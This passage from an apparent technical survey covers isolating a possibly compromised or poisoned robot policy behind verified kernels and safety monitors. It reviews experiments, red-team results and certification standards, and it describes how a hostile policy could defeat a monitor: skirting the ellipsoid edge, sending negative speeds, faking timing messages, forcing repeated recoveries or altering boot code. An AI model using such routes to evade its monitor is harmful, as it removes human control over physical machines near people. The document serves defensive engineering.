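| | Pendulum | Rover |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the policy | 769 parameters | About 10,700 parameters |
| Software under the monitor | Erika3, a small real-time operating system | Ubuntu Linux and ROS 2, a common robotics framework |
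| Processor cores (policy, monitor) | 3 and 1 | 2 and 2 |
| Monitor's sensors | Two angle encoders | Laser scanner |
| Control period | 4 ms | 100 ms |
| Monitor's rule | Stay inside an ellipsoid of recoverable states | Slow down near obstacles, then stop |

The pendulum's recoverable set has no exact formula, so Nesti and colleagues fitted the largest ellipsoid they could find inside it. The state x consists of the two angles and their rates of change. The ellipsoid contains every state for which

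xᵀPx < 1

where P is a fixed 4-by-4 matrix. The value is zero when the pendulum is perfectly balanced and rises as it tips. The monitor runs every 2 milliseconds. It switches to the fallback controller when the state leaves the ellipsoid, and returns control to the network once the value drops below 0.1. Because the value grows with the square of the distance from balance, the pendulum must first come back to within about a third of the way to the boundary.

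In the main test, a strong push disturbed the pendulum and the network drove it further towards instability. The monitor then switched to the fallback controller, which brought the rod back.

Over 10,000 cycles, the round trip from the monitor's partition through the neural network took between 0.289 and 3.976 milliseconds, so the slowest left 24 microseconds of the 4-millisecond period. The network needs only about 640 multiplications, so Linux and the communication between partitions probably took up most of that time. A late answer should not topple the pendulum, because the monitor checks for fresh messages and can use the fallback controller instead. The slowest times for the measured steps on the monitor's side add up to less than 13 microseconds.

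The prototype also omits a check that the Simplex proof needs. The monitor tests the pendulum's present state, but not the state that the network's next command would produce. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee requires this prediction, but they left it out because time and computing resources were short and because the true recoverable set is larger than the ellipsoid. They saw no failure in extensive experiments, but those experiments used a network meant to balance the rod. A hostile network could hold the pendulum at the edge of the ellipsoid and then command full voltage. Given the 13-microsecond figure, there seems to be time for this prediction.

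### The rover and its simulated attack

The rover's monitor uses simpler rules, based on three distances from the laser scan, one straight ahead and one at 45 degrees to each side. As an obstacle gets closer, the monitor caps the speed at 1.5 m/s, then at 1 m/s, and finally stops the rover until a person releases it. The team set these thresholds by experiment because the wheels slip on the corridor floor. They tested the forward thresholds by driving the rover toward a wall at close to its top speed of about 3 m/s, and it stopped in time.

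They also threw a cardboard box in front of the moving rover. The monitor issued a stop command within one 100-millisecond scan, during which a rover at top speed would travel 30 centimetres. In a separate measurement, more than 99% of 10,000 round trips between the partitions took 10 microseconds or less, negligible compared with the scan time.

In the simulated attack, an outside user sent the policy's partition a number that doubled the network's speed commands, raising their maximum from 1 m/s to 2 m/s. The rover swayed more than usual, and the monitor slowed it in the bends and wherever it came too close to a wall. The rover reached the end of the corridor without a safety stop.

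This was a mild attack, and Nesti and colleagues say it might not count as a proper cyberattack. The network was still producing commands for driving down the corridor, only faster. An attacker who controlled the partition could instead have steered straight at a wall, sent malformed data or flooded the shared memory. CLARE can partition the cache and reserve memory bandwidth, but the experiments included no attack on either defence or on the hypervisor itself.

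The side thresholds are a more serious weakness. The corridor is only about two metres wide, and larger thresholds would have caused many unnecessary stops, so the team set them below the braking distance from top speed. The team justifies this on the grounds that the network's last layer cannot output more than 1 m/s. But that layer is part of the untrusted policy, and an attacker inside the policy's partition can bypass it. The simulated attack had already broken the assumption, although no collision followed in that run.

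The network's output range also includes negative speeds, which would make the rover reverse. The monitor has no rear distance to check because the rover is only supposed to drive forwards. To guard against a hostile policy, it would have to reject all negative speeds.

The rover's trusted computing base is also large, because its monitor depends on Linux and ROS 2 working correctly. The monitor runs on a stripped-down Ubuntu without internet access, which shuts out remote attackers. The team chose Linux for its ready-made sensor drivers and reports that ROS 2 sometimes behaved unexpectedly.

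Both networks are tiny. A robot policy with 3 billion parameters is about 280,000 times the size of the rover's. Neither prototype used a graphics processor, so the tests do not cover the problems that accelerators cause. Three of the seven researchers have ties to Accelerat, the company behind CLARE. Two sit on its board and hold shares, and one works there. These ties do not invalidate the measurements, but an independent attack on the hypervisor would give stronger evidence of whether the isolation holds.

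### A helicopter under attack

Professional attackers have tested isolation much harder on aircraft. For its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme, the US defence research agency DARPA hired a red team, specialists who attack a system to find its weaknesses. One target was the Unmanned Little Bird, a Boeing helicopter that can fly itself. Its designers had built the original version for safety but not for security. Klein, Andronick and colleagues report in *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* that in 2013 the red team gained enough control of that version to crash it or send it anywhere they chose.

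The helicopter has a flight computer, which keeps it in the air, and a mission computer, which handles navigation and communication with the ground. Boeing's engineers rebuilt the mission computer's software in stages:

1. They moved all of the existing software into one Linux virtual machine on seL4. This added no security by itself.
2. They split it into several virtual machines with narrow connections between them.
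3. They replaced the most important parts, including the encryption and the mission manager, with small programs that run directly on seL4. The camera and Wi-Fi software stayed in Linux.

In February 2017, the rebuilt helicopter flew a route in Arizona while under attack from rogue camera software and a virus planted with a USB stick during maintenance. The red team had all the code and documentation, and the engineers had given them root access (full control of Linux) in the camera's partition. The attack compromised some subsystems but did not affect the flight, and the safety pilot on board never touched the controls. WIRED's *Computer Scientists Close In on Perfect, Hack-Proof Code* reports that the red team had spent six weeks with the helicopter without breaking its defences.

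This is good evidence that a separation kernel can contain an attacker who controls a whole partition, the most severe of the four threat cases. It is also evidence that ordinary engineers can do the work, since Boeing's staff were not specialists in formal proof. However, according to Trustworthy Systems' *SMACCM*, the aircraft part of HACMS cost 18 million dollars over four and a half years, which paid for five organisations and work on two vehicles.

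The helicopter test differs from the robot case mainly because the helicopter's camera had no authority over its flight. The attackers could only send false data to the mission manager, which had to check it. A robot's policy must be able to send motion commands, so isolation cannot stop it from sending bad ones. Klein and colleagues say their method suits properties that the arrangement of components can enforce, but brings diminishing returns when safety depends on large trusted components. In a robot that works near people, the monitor and its sensors may well be such components.

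At the DEF CON hacking convention in August 2021, DARPA invited anyone to try to take over a smaller HACMS vehicle, a quadcopter. No one succeeded, DARPA's Ray Richards told Air Force Magazine. In an accompanying video, a red team used an unpatched flaw in the video camera of a quadcopter with conventional software to break into its mission control system, according to Potomac Officers Club's *DARPA Showcases Hacker-Proof Software at 2021 DEF CON* (2021).

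The public challenge adds little evidence to the red-team result. Convention visitors have a few days at most, and a count of successful break-ins does not measure how many people tried or how skilled they were.

### Checking an untrusted planner

A successor project isolated software that decides where an aircraft goes, which is closer to the robot's problem. *Cyber Assured Systems Engineering at Scale* (Cofer, Amundson and colleagues, 2022) describes a surveillance drone whose flight planner runs under Linux in a virtual machine on seL4. The team treated the planner as a likely source of attacks.

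Three small components check the planner's work. A filter passes only correctly formed flight plans. One monitor raises an alarm if a plan enters a forbidden zone or leaves the permitted area, and another if the planner stops responding. The software tools generate most of these components from formal specifications, along with a proof that the machine code matches the specifications. Cofer and colleagues report that the system withstood a variety of cyberattacks.

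This method could reduce the risk of programming errors in a robot's monitor, but the generated code uses garbage collection, which reclaims unused memory automatically and can pause the program at unpredictable moments. The team had no trouble with this but cautions against relying on it where timing must be strictly predictable. A short pause that hardly matters when checking a flight plan matters more in a monitor that has to brake an arm within a few milliseconds.

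The aircraft's rules are also easier to write than a robot's, because forbidden zones are fixed on a map while a worker's hand moves. A plan can stay inside the permitted area and still require sharper turns than the aircraft can make, so the flight computer has to handle that limit.

### Harmful commands in the correct format

A correctly formatted command from an authorised sender can still bring down a drone. Amorim, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks*, point out that HACMS did not address such commands. They combined HACMS's seL4 isolation with DATUM, a monitor that checks each message against rules about its values and order.

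Their attacker controls both the ground station and the drone's network software. seL4 keeps the network software in one Linux virtual machine and the flight software in another, so every command from the ground has to pass through DATUM. The team tested three attacks on the popular flight programs ArduPilot and PX4:

- The attacker changes the limit on how fast the drone may pitch. PX4 accepts values up to 1,800 degrees per second, but with certain other settings high, an earlier study crashed a drone at just 221.
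- The attacker opens the parachute while the drone is climbing. ArduPilot's documentation rules this out, but the software did not enforce the rule.
- The attacker announces one number of waypoints and sends another, which can leave old waypoints in memory for a later flight.

DATUM detected all three attacks. The first shows that choosing the right rule can be difficult, because a value may be safe or dangerous depending on other settings. The paper's example of a suitable rule multiplies three of the drone's settings, each with an adjustable weight, and rejects any pitch rate above the product. With positive weights, a kernel enforcing this rule would allow faster pitching as the settings rise, even though the crash occurred when two of them were high. One of the three is also zero by default in PX4, which would make the permitted rate zero.

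The added protection also slowed the messages. The table shows the average delay.

| Configuration | ArduPilot | PX4 |
|---|---|---|
| Linux alone | 3.4 ms | 1.0 ms |
| With seL4 isolation | 3.8 ms | 6.7 ms |
| With seL4 isolation and DATUM | 4.1 ms | 6.9 ms |

Most of the extra time came from the isolation rather than the checks. Amorim and colleagues attribute this to their method of passing data between the virtual machines, which they expect to improve. Six extra milliseconds hardly matter for occasional commands from the ground, but they exceed the 5-millisecond cycle in the earlier delay budget for a robot's monitor.

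All of these results come from simulation. The design also assumes that the attacker has not compromised the flight software, which controls the motors. A robot's policy is partly like the ground station, whose commands DATUM checks. But if a learned policy replaced the flight software, nothing in this design would check its commands to the motors.

### A monitor on its own hardware

*S3A* (Mohan, Bak and colleagues, 2012) describes a system designed for cases where malware already has administrator rights on the main computer. The paper's example is Stuxnet, a worm that reprogrammed industrial controllers so that they damaged the motors they were running.

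An ordinary Linux computer balanced an upright rod on a moving cart. The monitor and fallback controller ran on an FPGA, a chip with configurable circuits, and the rod's sensors and the cart's motor connected to that chip. The computer could therefore send the FPGA any command, but the FPGA controlled which command reached the motor.

The FPGA monitored the rod and also timed the computer's control program, which normally took 4.8 to 5.4 microseconds per run. The computer sent a message at the start and end of each run, and the FPGA took over if the time between the messages fell outside 4.6 to 5.7 microseconds. It could therefore detect altered code within 5.7 microseconds. When the team had the computer command full voltage to knock the rod over, a monitor that checked only the rod and cart took about 100 milliseconds to detect the attack.

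The timing check would be much less useful for a large policy. Neural networks on graphics processors vary in how long they take to run, so the permitted interval would have to be wide. Poisoning a network changes the values of its weights but usually not the number of calculations, so a poisoned policy would take about as long to run as a sound one. Mohan and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with full control of the computer might also learn to send the messages at the right moments.

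The researchers tested only imitation malware, which they made by adding loops of arithmetic to the control program. They got steady timings by disabling interrupts and switching off a neighbouring processor core.

The design's lasting value is its separate hardware, which leaves the final decision with the FPGA even if the attacker fakes every timing message. But the FPGA checks only for the dangers its designers thought of. Stuxnet drove one motor at 1,410 hertz, then 2, then 1,604, when the motor's normal range was 807 to 1,210. Mohan and colleagues note that a monitor without a rule against this would have let the commands through.

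### A monitor over a human pilot

The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System has far more service experience than any of these prototypes. The pilot is the untrusted controller in this case. The system continually predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored terrain map. If a crash is imminent and the pilot does not react, the system rolls the aircraft upright, pulls into a 5-g climb and then returns control to the pilot.

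Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* reports that the test programme for the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) flew 103 flights, with 1,670 automatic recoveries and no failures. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* reports that the system has saved 12 aircraft and 13 pilots since late 2014 and is installed on more than 600 F-16s. The U.S. Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) shows a technician servicing its components in March 2026, so it is still in use.

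These results show that a monitor can predict danger, take over a fast machine and return control safely, and can do so for years outside the laboratory. The margins are narrow because pilots must be able to fly low without constant interruptions. The system's requirements therefore put doing no harm first, then avoiding interference, then preventing collisions. For a monitor over a hostile policy, preventing collisions would have to rank above avoiding interference.

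The test record is also less reassuring when a policy can provoke recoveries on purpose. The tests had no failures in 1,670 recoveries, which puts the failure rate below about 0.18% at 95% confidence under similar conditions. That bound is excellent for a pilot who may need one rescue in a career, but if a compromised policy forced a thousand recoveries a day, it would allow nearly two failures daily.

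A monitor can also fail just when it is needed, as happened in an accident in South Korea. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that an F-16 lost its inertial navigation, parts of its displays and its collision avoidance system within 30 seconds. The pilot could no longer reliably tell where the horizon was and could not start an automatic recovery. On a robot, an attacker could try to cause simultaneous failures like these, for example by attacking a power supply or sensor that the policy and the monitor share.

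The pilots were also not trying to crash. A hostile pilot could fly into another aircraft, which this system does not prevent. Terrain is a simpler hazard than people, too, because it does not move, so an accurate map of it stays accurate.

### The missing combination

None of these systems combined a large vision-language-action model with a verified kernel and a monitor of physical motion. Nesti and colleagues used neural controllers, but on a hypervisor without proofs like seL4's. The HACMS helicopter and the surveillance drone used seL4, but their untrusted partitions held camera software and a conventional planner. The safety filters described earlier ran with a model of several billion parameters, but their tests measured collisions and completed tasks, not resistance to an attacker who controls the policy's computer.

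Together, these results are no substitute for testing a complete robot, because a large policy's graphics processor and a monitor's richer sensors add the complications described earlier. A convincing trial would use a real arm and give a red team root access to the policy's partition, including its graphics processor. The team could send any command while flooding the memory, and instruments on a dummy hand and chest would record whether the arm ever exceeded its limits.

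## Certification: what has been approved and on what evidence

Few robot makers can have a red team attack their product for six weeks, as DARPA did with its helicopter. Most rely on outside assessors to check the evidence against standards. The assessors' approvals show which parts of the architecture they examined and which threats they considered.

Standards for aircraft, cars and machines have much the same rules for software that shares a computer. Normally, all of it has to meet the strictest standard that any of it needs, because a fault in one program might disturb the others. If the designer shows that the less critical software cannot interfere with the rest, that software can meet a lower standard, or sometimes none. Safety then depends on whatever keeps the programs apart, and DornerWorks' *The Open Source, Formally-Proven seL4 Microkernel* notes that a partitioning operating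 system needs certification to the highest level of any partition it supports.

### The bargain in three sectors

DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, has five levels based on the worst effect a failure could have. According to the seL4 Foundation, Level A covers failures that may cause deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft, and has 71 objectives. Level E covers failures with no effect on safety and has no objectives. Many of the objectives involve tracing code back to written requirements, which nobody knows how to do for the weights of a neural network.

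A companion standard, DO-297, covers integrated modular avionics, in which one computer hosts many aircraft functions. It lets an authority accept the computer and its partitioning first, then each application, and then the complete system. Developers can reuse the accepted pieces on another aircraft, or change one application without reverifying the others. A robot maker that retrains its policy every month would need a similar arrangement.

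In aviation, a high-assurance monitor can only partly relax the requirements on the policy it checks. Under the guideline ARP4754, if an error in the policy and a failure of the monitor could together cause a catastrophe, the policy must meet at least Level C even when the monitor meets Level A, the strictest level. Level C has 62 objectives, so a large neural network would still be very hard to approve.

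ASTM F3269 is for functions that cannot meet such objectives. The first version, from 2017, covered drones, and a 2021 revision added other aircraft. It describes a Simplex architecture in which a monitor and one or more recovery functions bound the behaviour of an untrusted "complex function". The designer needs strong evidence for the monitor and the recovery functions, and much less for the complex function. F3269 gives designers a recognised way to make this argument, but an aviation authority still has to accept the argument for each aircraft.

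For road vehicles, ISO 26262 sets four Automotive Safety Integrity Levels (ASILs), from A (least strict) to D (strictest). The level depends on how severe an injury could be, how often the situation arises and how easily the driver could prevent harm. Functions below level A need only ordinary quality management (QM).

Software with different safety levels can share a computer if the designer shows "freedom from interference", meaning that a failure in one element cannot spread to another and break a safety requirement. ISO 26262 covers interference through timing, memory and exchanged information. A separation kernel must control the same three routes, but the standard's examples are mostly accidental faults, such as a message that arrives twice.

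Under ISO 26262, a designer can also split one requirement between two sufficiently independent elements. An ASIL D requirement can become C plus A, B plus B, or D plus QM. Only the last option, with the monitor at D and the policy at QM, is suitable when the policy may be compromised. If both were at level B, a compromised policy would leave the monitor to meet the whole requirement with less evidence than level D requires.

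ISO 13849, a machinery standard, grades safety functions by performance level, from a to e. IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, uses four safety integrity levels (SILs). Under both, the designer draws a boundary around the parts that carry out safety functions, and only those parts need a level, so a policy outside the boundary doesn't need one. If the policy and the monitor share a computer, an annex to IEC 61508 lists techniques for keeping them from interfering with each other.

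IEC 61508 allows some credit for an ordinary controller outside the boundary, but the designer may not assume that it fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours. A designer who expects a hostile policy should take no credit for the controller.

### What the failure rates leave out

The table gives the main targets for dangerous failures. The aviation figure applies to each catastrophic failure condition of a large aeroplane, while the others apply to a safety function or goal.

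| Framework | Grade | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Large aeroplanes | Catastrophic | Below 10^-9 |
| ISO 26262 | ASIL D | Below 10^-8 |
| ISO 26262 | ASIL B and C | Below 10^-7 |
| ISO 13849 / IEC 61508 | Level e / SIL 3 | 10^-8 to 10^-7 |
| ISO 13849 / IEC 61508 | Level d / SIL 2 | 10^-7 to 10^-6 |

These rates mainly describe random hardware failures. The designer calculates one by adding the rates for each part of the chain from sensor to motor. For example, a scanner might contribute 2 × 10^-7 failures per hour, the monitor's processor 1 × 10^-7 and the motor cut-offs 3 × 10^-7. The total of 6 × 10^-7, or one dangerous failure in about 190 years of continuous running, is within the range for level d.

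Software does not wear out, so the standards control programming errors through reviews, tests and coding rules instead of a failure rate. If the monitor has the integer bug described earlier, it accepts the most negative number as a safe speed. The calculated failure rate stays at 6 × 10^-7 because no component has broken, but a hostile policy can send that speed within a second of starting, on every robot with the same software.

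A hostile policy also makes hardware faults more dangerous. If a scanner silently fails on a robot with a sound policy, the robot will usually avoid people anyway, and a technician may find the fault before anyone gets hurt. A hostile policy can keep testing the monitor and exploit the fault as soon as somebody is within reach. At the rate above, a fleet of 1,000 robots that each run 6,000 hours a year would have three or four such faults annually.

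IEC 61508 has a separate set of figures for safety functions that have to act no more than once a year. A designer who plans for a hostile policy cannot use them, because the policy controls how often the monitor has to act. The standard also calls for a security threat analysis if malicious action is reasonably foreseeable, but gives no method for turning the result into a failure rate.

### Separation kernels tested against attackers

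Common Criteria, the international standard for evaluating security products, deals with attackers directly. Its seven Evaluation Assurance Levels (EALs) indicate only how thoroughly evaluators examined a product. The vendor defines what the product protects, and from whom, in a document called a security target. A plus sign after the level means the vendor met additional requirements.

The best-known high-robustness evaluation covered INTEGRITY-178B, a separation kernel from Green Hills Software. Route Fifty's *Integrity OS awarded first high-robustness evaluation* (2008) reports that evaluation of the kernel's source code began in 2005. In 2008, the kernel was found to meet the Separation Kernel Protection Profile, a set of requirements that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had published in 2007.

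*Validation Report Green Hills Software INTEGRITY-178B Separation Kernel* (2008), published by NIAP, the US evaluation scheme, describes how the kernel was tested. Green Hills' automated tests exercised every instruction and every branch in the code, and a commercial laboratory reran them all. An NSA team then attacked the kernel with its own tools and concluded that it could resist a highly capable attacker. This is much stronger evidence that the kernel can withstand hostile software than a failure rate would be.

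However, the evaluation covered only one version of the kernel on one circuit board with a PowerPC processor, and it excluded device drivers that run with the kernel's privileges. NIAP also assumed that software in the partitions was trustworthy enough to outweigh the risk that it would use covert channels. A compromised policy does not meet that assumption, though covert channels threaten cryptographic keys more than speed limits.

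The product's assurance level is also easy to misread. NIAP found in 2008 that the product technically met no EAL because the protection profile had its own assurance requirements. NIAP's *Common Criteria Certificate* (2011) for a later version lists the level as "EAL 6+, High Robustness".

NIAP and the NSA withdrew the Separation Kernel Protection Profile in 2011. NSA's *NIAP and COTS Product Evaluations* cites difficulties with keeping the assurance up to date, and with scalability, cost and complexity on complex commodity platforms. A modern robot computer, with many cores and a graphics processor, is such a platform. The NSA still considered separation kernels a sound design choice but decided to evaluate whole systems instead of kernels alone, according to Aviation Today's *Relevance of Separation Kernel Protection Profile for Avionics Systems Debated* (2020).

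Aviation Today also reports a dispute over the value of the old certificates. Markus Jastroch of SYSGO, a German competitor, said that to his company's knowledge nobody had maintained them since 2011, so the certified versions still contained any vulnerabilities discovered later. Richard Jaenicke of Green Hills called this technically correct but irrelevant, because his company works with customers to address new threats and supplies evidence at the same level. Both companies have a commercial interest in the dispute, but Jaenicke's answer implies that customers may not be running the version that the NSA attacked.

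SYSGO's own kernel, PikeOS, has more recent certificates. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI, 2018) certified version 4.2.2 at EAL 3 with one addition. Version 5.1.3 reached EAL 5 with several additions, one of which requires evaluators to test the kernel against attackers with high attack potential. BSI's *PikeOS Separation Kernel, Version 5.1.3* (2022) lists that certificate as valid until September 2027. Kernkonzept reports that BSI recertified its L4Re kernel in April 2026 under the EU's new certification scheme.

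| Kernel | Certified | Level |
|---|---|---|
| INTEGRITY-178B | 2008 | High Robustness |
| INTEGRITY-178B, later version | January 2011 | EAL 6+, High Robustness |
| PikeOS 4.2.2 | 2018 | EAL 3+ |
| PikeOS 5.1.3 | September 2022 | EAL 5+ |
| PikeOS 5.1.3 for an NXP processor | September 2023 | EAL 5+ |
| L4Re 1.0.2 | April 2026 | EAL 4+ |

### Time, cost and reuse

Vendors rarely publish what an evaluation costs, but the dates give some idea of the effort. The first INTEGRITY-178B evaluation took about three years. The PikeOS certificate for the NXP processor came only a year after the general PikeOS certificate. According to BSI (2023), the evaluators reused specific results from the earlier evaluation and added some software for that processor, including a network driver and the driver that supports virtual machines. The INTEGRITY-178B and PikeOS cases are not directly comparable, because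 the NXP evaluation began with a kernel that BSI had already certified.

Some evidence can also serve several purposes. Green Hills Software's *Security-Critical Overview* reports that INTEGRITY-178 met the NSA's profile as well as DO-178B Level A, the strictest level in the previous edition of that standard. Evertiq reports that customers can use SYSGO's evidence when they apply security standards for aircraft, cars and railways. However, SYSGO's *Common Criteria* notes that the standard package of evidence leaves out the board support software, so each new board needs more work.

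BSI notes that other European countries in the older mutual recognition agreement accept the 2023 certificate only up to the requirements of EAL 4. The worldwide agreement covers only the EAL 2 requirements and flaw remediation. Kernkonzept expects the new EU scheme to remove the need for national recognition procedures within the EU.

### What the PikeOS certificate excludes

Evaluators of PikeOS considered a threat close to the worst case for a robot. SYSGO's *Security Target PikeOS Separation Kernel v5.1.3* (2022) defines the attacker as potentially malicious software in an ordinary partition. The kernel has to stop this software from reading or changing other partitions' data, using up their resources or calling management functions. The company that builds a product on PikeOS, called the "integrator", may put any software in such a partition, so a robot maker could replace its policy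 without changing the part that BSI certified.

SYSGO also lists what the integrator has to guarantee:

- The processor, firmware and bootloader work correctly and have no hidden effects on security.
- Drivers and other privileged software follow SYSGO's rules and do not undermine the partitions.
- The people who configure the system are trustworthy and competent.
- Any remaining risk from covert channels is acceptable, since SYSGO cannot rule them out on imperfect hardware.

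The policy's graphics processor could put the system outside the scope of the certificate. If a device can write to any memory and no IOMMU confines it, SYSGO classes the software that controls the device as privileged. The integrator must then ensure that this software is "non-evil", and nobody can establish this for a learned policy.

The certificate only partly covers timing. SYSGO includes processor time among the resources the kernel protects, but not memory bandwidth. The certificate is therefore weak evidence that the kernel can protect against the kind of hostile memory traffic that slowed programs 88-fold on a Raspberry Pi 5.

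The hardware also has to match. For 64-bit Arm, SYSGO lists the Cortex-A35, A53, A57 and A72 cores. NVIDIA's Orin uses the newer Cortex-A78AE, so a robot built on Orin would need further evaluation. Even on a listed core, the integrator has to read a security bulletin and deal with the vulnerabilities evaluators found.

### Why seL4's proofs are not a certificate

In some respects, the proofs about seL4 go further than any certificate requires. The seL4 Foundation points out that EAL 7, the highest level, requires formal models of a product's security policy, functions and design, but only an informal argument that the code matches the design. seL4's proofs also cover the code. ISO 26262 requires less than EAL 7, since it only recommends formal verification at its two highest levels and accepts testing against a formal specification.

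But certification covers much more than whether code matches its specification. Common Criteria has five other classes of requirements, including testing, vulnerability assessment and how the developer manages the product over its life. DO-178C also requires the developer to show that the kernel's requirements follow from those of the aircraft.

DO-178C has a supplement on formal methods, DO-333, under which a proof can replace some other forms of verification. An applicant who relies on seL4's proof has to justify every assumption behind it, including that seL4's unverified boot and assembly code is correct. Another supplement, DO-330, covers the tools that check the proof, and its requirements are stricter if the applicant uses the proof to skip other verification. The seL4 Foundation does not know of anyone who has qualified the proof checker, Isabelle/HOL, for this purpose, though it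 expects the tool could meet the requirements.

### Standards for AI

Standards bodies have begun to address the architecture described here. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) covers using AI inside a safety function, using AI to design a safety function, and using safety functions without AI to protect people from equipment that AI controls. A conventional monitor on a learned policy is an example of the third.

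TR 5469 is a technical report, so it gives information but sets no requirements. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, is due to have three parts, covering requirements (Part 1), guidance (Part 2) and examples (Part 3). Part 1 was registered as a project in May 2024, and Part 3 was at the committee draft stage when comments closed in April 2026.

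In aviation, EASA's 2024 concept paper on machine learning covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them, but leaves more autonomous systems for later. In November 2025, EASA proposed more detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. EASA relies heavily on evidence about the learned component, such as how the developer chose the training data and tested the model. A monitor that works with any policy reduces the need for that evidence, but EASA would have to agree that the monitor bounds every dangerous behaviour.

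### The EU's new rules for machinery

The Northern Ireland Assembly confirms that a new EU Machinery Regulation will replace the 2006 Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. According to *The regulation of machinery products increases focus on cybersecurity*, from the Swedish research institute RISE, control systems will have to withstand deliberate attempts to create hazardous situations. The regulation's text refers to reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties. That wording fits an attacker who steers a policy through its camera or takes over its partition, but it fits less well when the policy learned a bad goal in training, because no third party is involved.

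Some older European Union requirements also affect the monitor. Nothing may prevent a machine from stopping once it has received a stop command, and if one component of a protective device fails, the moving parts must stop or be prevented from starting. A loss of power or network connection must not cause a moving part or a held object to fall. A vacuum gripper can meet this last requirement with a mechanical backup, but a walking robot will find it harder to meet.

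In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved machinery out of the main high-risk regime of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. The European Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* objects that the move temporarily leaves AI safety components in machinery without AI-specific obligations. EUROGIP, a French occupational-risk organisation, notes in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that the general health and safety requirements still apply, but harmonised machinery standards on AI are not yet available. In the meantime, makers can use standards adopted under the AI Act, as *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains.

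The 2026 regulation also redefines "safety component", one of the terms used to decide whether an AI system is high-risk. A component qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure endangers them. A neural network that detects people for the monitor clearly meets the first test. The European Union excludes AI intended solely for purposes such as automation, so a policy that only moves goods does not meet that test.

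The second test is harder to apply to a policy. A maker could argue that a policy failure endangers nobody because the monitor contains it. The policy's legal status would depend on the same claim of independence that supports the lower standard in other sectors. If an assessor rejected that claim, the policy might also have to meet the requirements for high-risk AI.

### Security duties and the problem of updates

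Designers can use IEC 62443, a family of standards for industrial security, to describe the barrier around a policy. They group parts of a system with similar security needs into zones and join the zones with controlled "conduits". The policy's partition could be one zone and the monitor's another, with the command channel as the conduit between them. The standards define four security levels by the attacker's means, from casual misuse at level 1 to sophisticated attackers with extensive resources at level 4. These levels have no equivalent in failures per hour.

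The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for products with digital elements. Its main obligations apply from 11 December 2027, but manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since September 2026. They will also have to fix vulnerabilities during a product's support period. IBF Solutions describes an industry proposal to delay the Machinery Regulation's security requirements until 11 December 2027, partly because prEN 50742, a planned standard on protection against corruption, was late.

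The duty to fix vulnerabilities conflicts with the way certificates work. A BSI certificate applies only to a specific version, and BSI recommends reassessment about once a year where a larger system depends on the result. Suppose someone discovers that a flaw in a certified kernel lets the policy reach the monitor's memory. Installing the fix at once would put the robots on a version that no evaluator has examined, but waiting for a new certificate would leave them running one that attackers know how to break.

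### Whether safety and security cases can be joined

No assessor is publicly known to have approved a robot or vehicle on a safety argument that assumes its learned policy may be hostile. The closest precedents each cover part of this argument: evaluators have tested separation kernels against malicious partitions, ASTM F3269 describes how to bound an untrusted function, and machinery assessors routinely approve protective stops that work whatever the main controller does. No publicly known approval combines these and also covers the monitor's logic, sensors and timing under attack.

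An approval like that would need both a safety case and a security case. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a machine is acceptably safe. A security case is a similar argument about attacks. Experts disagree about whether to combine the two cases.

Robin Bloomfield and colleagues argued in 2013 that a system that is not secure is not safe, so a safety case has to take attacks into account. For the robot, a safety case that assumes that commands are not malicious no longer holds once an attacker controls the policy. Separate security and safety teams can also make conflicting choices. A security engineer may want the motor drives to ignore any message without a valid signature, while a safety engineer wants them to obey every stop command, whoever sent it.

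Supporters of separate safety and security cases point out that the two fields use different evidence and work at different speeds. Hardware failure rates change slowly, but a newly published vulnerability can invalidate a security case in a day. IEC TR 63069, a 2019 technical report, recommends coordinating the two analyses but keeping them distinct, with security measures protecting the safety functions. Aviation also separates them. DO-178C covers software safety, while airworthiness security has its own standards, including DO-326A, DO-355 and DO-356A, according to Aviation Today.

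The monitor makes this disagreement easier to manage. Its proof covers every possible command, so the safety case needs no estimate of how likely the policy is to be hostile. It does depend on the security case to show that the policy cannot alter the monitor, delay it or reach the motors by another route. The two cases can remain separate documents if both state these claims in the same words and the maker rechecks both with every security update.

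Adding the risk of hardware failure and the risk of attack into one number would be a mistake. An engineer can support a rate of 6 × 10^-7 hardware failures per hour with component data, but has no comparable data on how often attackers will find a way past a particular kernel.

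## Attack surfaces left when the kernel is correct

Even if the kernel and the monitor's code contain no errors, an attacker can still target the rest of the trusted computing base, which includes boot code, firmware, a configuration file, the stored limits, signing keys and the chip itself. A compromised policy can reach some of these on its own, while the others require a person with physical access to the machine, a stolen key or access to a supplier.

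### Boot code and firmware

Proofs about a kernel help only if the robot is running that kernel. Boot code runs first and with full privileges, so an attacker who changes it can load a different kernel, or the verified kernel with a different monitor. A compromised policy can make this change itself if its partition can write to the storage that holds the boot code, and the change takes effect at the next restart.

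*From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot safety from hardware to cloud services, warns that malicious firmware in a microcontroller can survive restarts and interfere with sensor readings or motor commands. Laser scanners and motor drives run firmware too, so the main computer's boot process is one of several that need protection.

The usual countermeasure is secure boot. *Towards Quantum-Resistant Trusted Computing* (2026) explains that it starts from a small piece of code that nobody can change, which checks that the next program is authentic before handing over control. Each program then checks the next. Feng and colleagues note that the chain normally ends at the operating system's kernel, so a policy's weights need a separate check. To limit physical harm, the designer should instead extend the chain to the monitor and the configuration file, since the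 monitor does not rely on the weights. Secure boot does not rule out flaws in the code it authenticates.

### Measured boot and attestation

Measured boot keeps a record of what the machine loaded. Before starting each program, the boot code computes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the program. It then updates a protected register:

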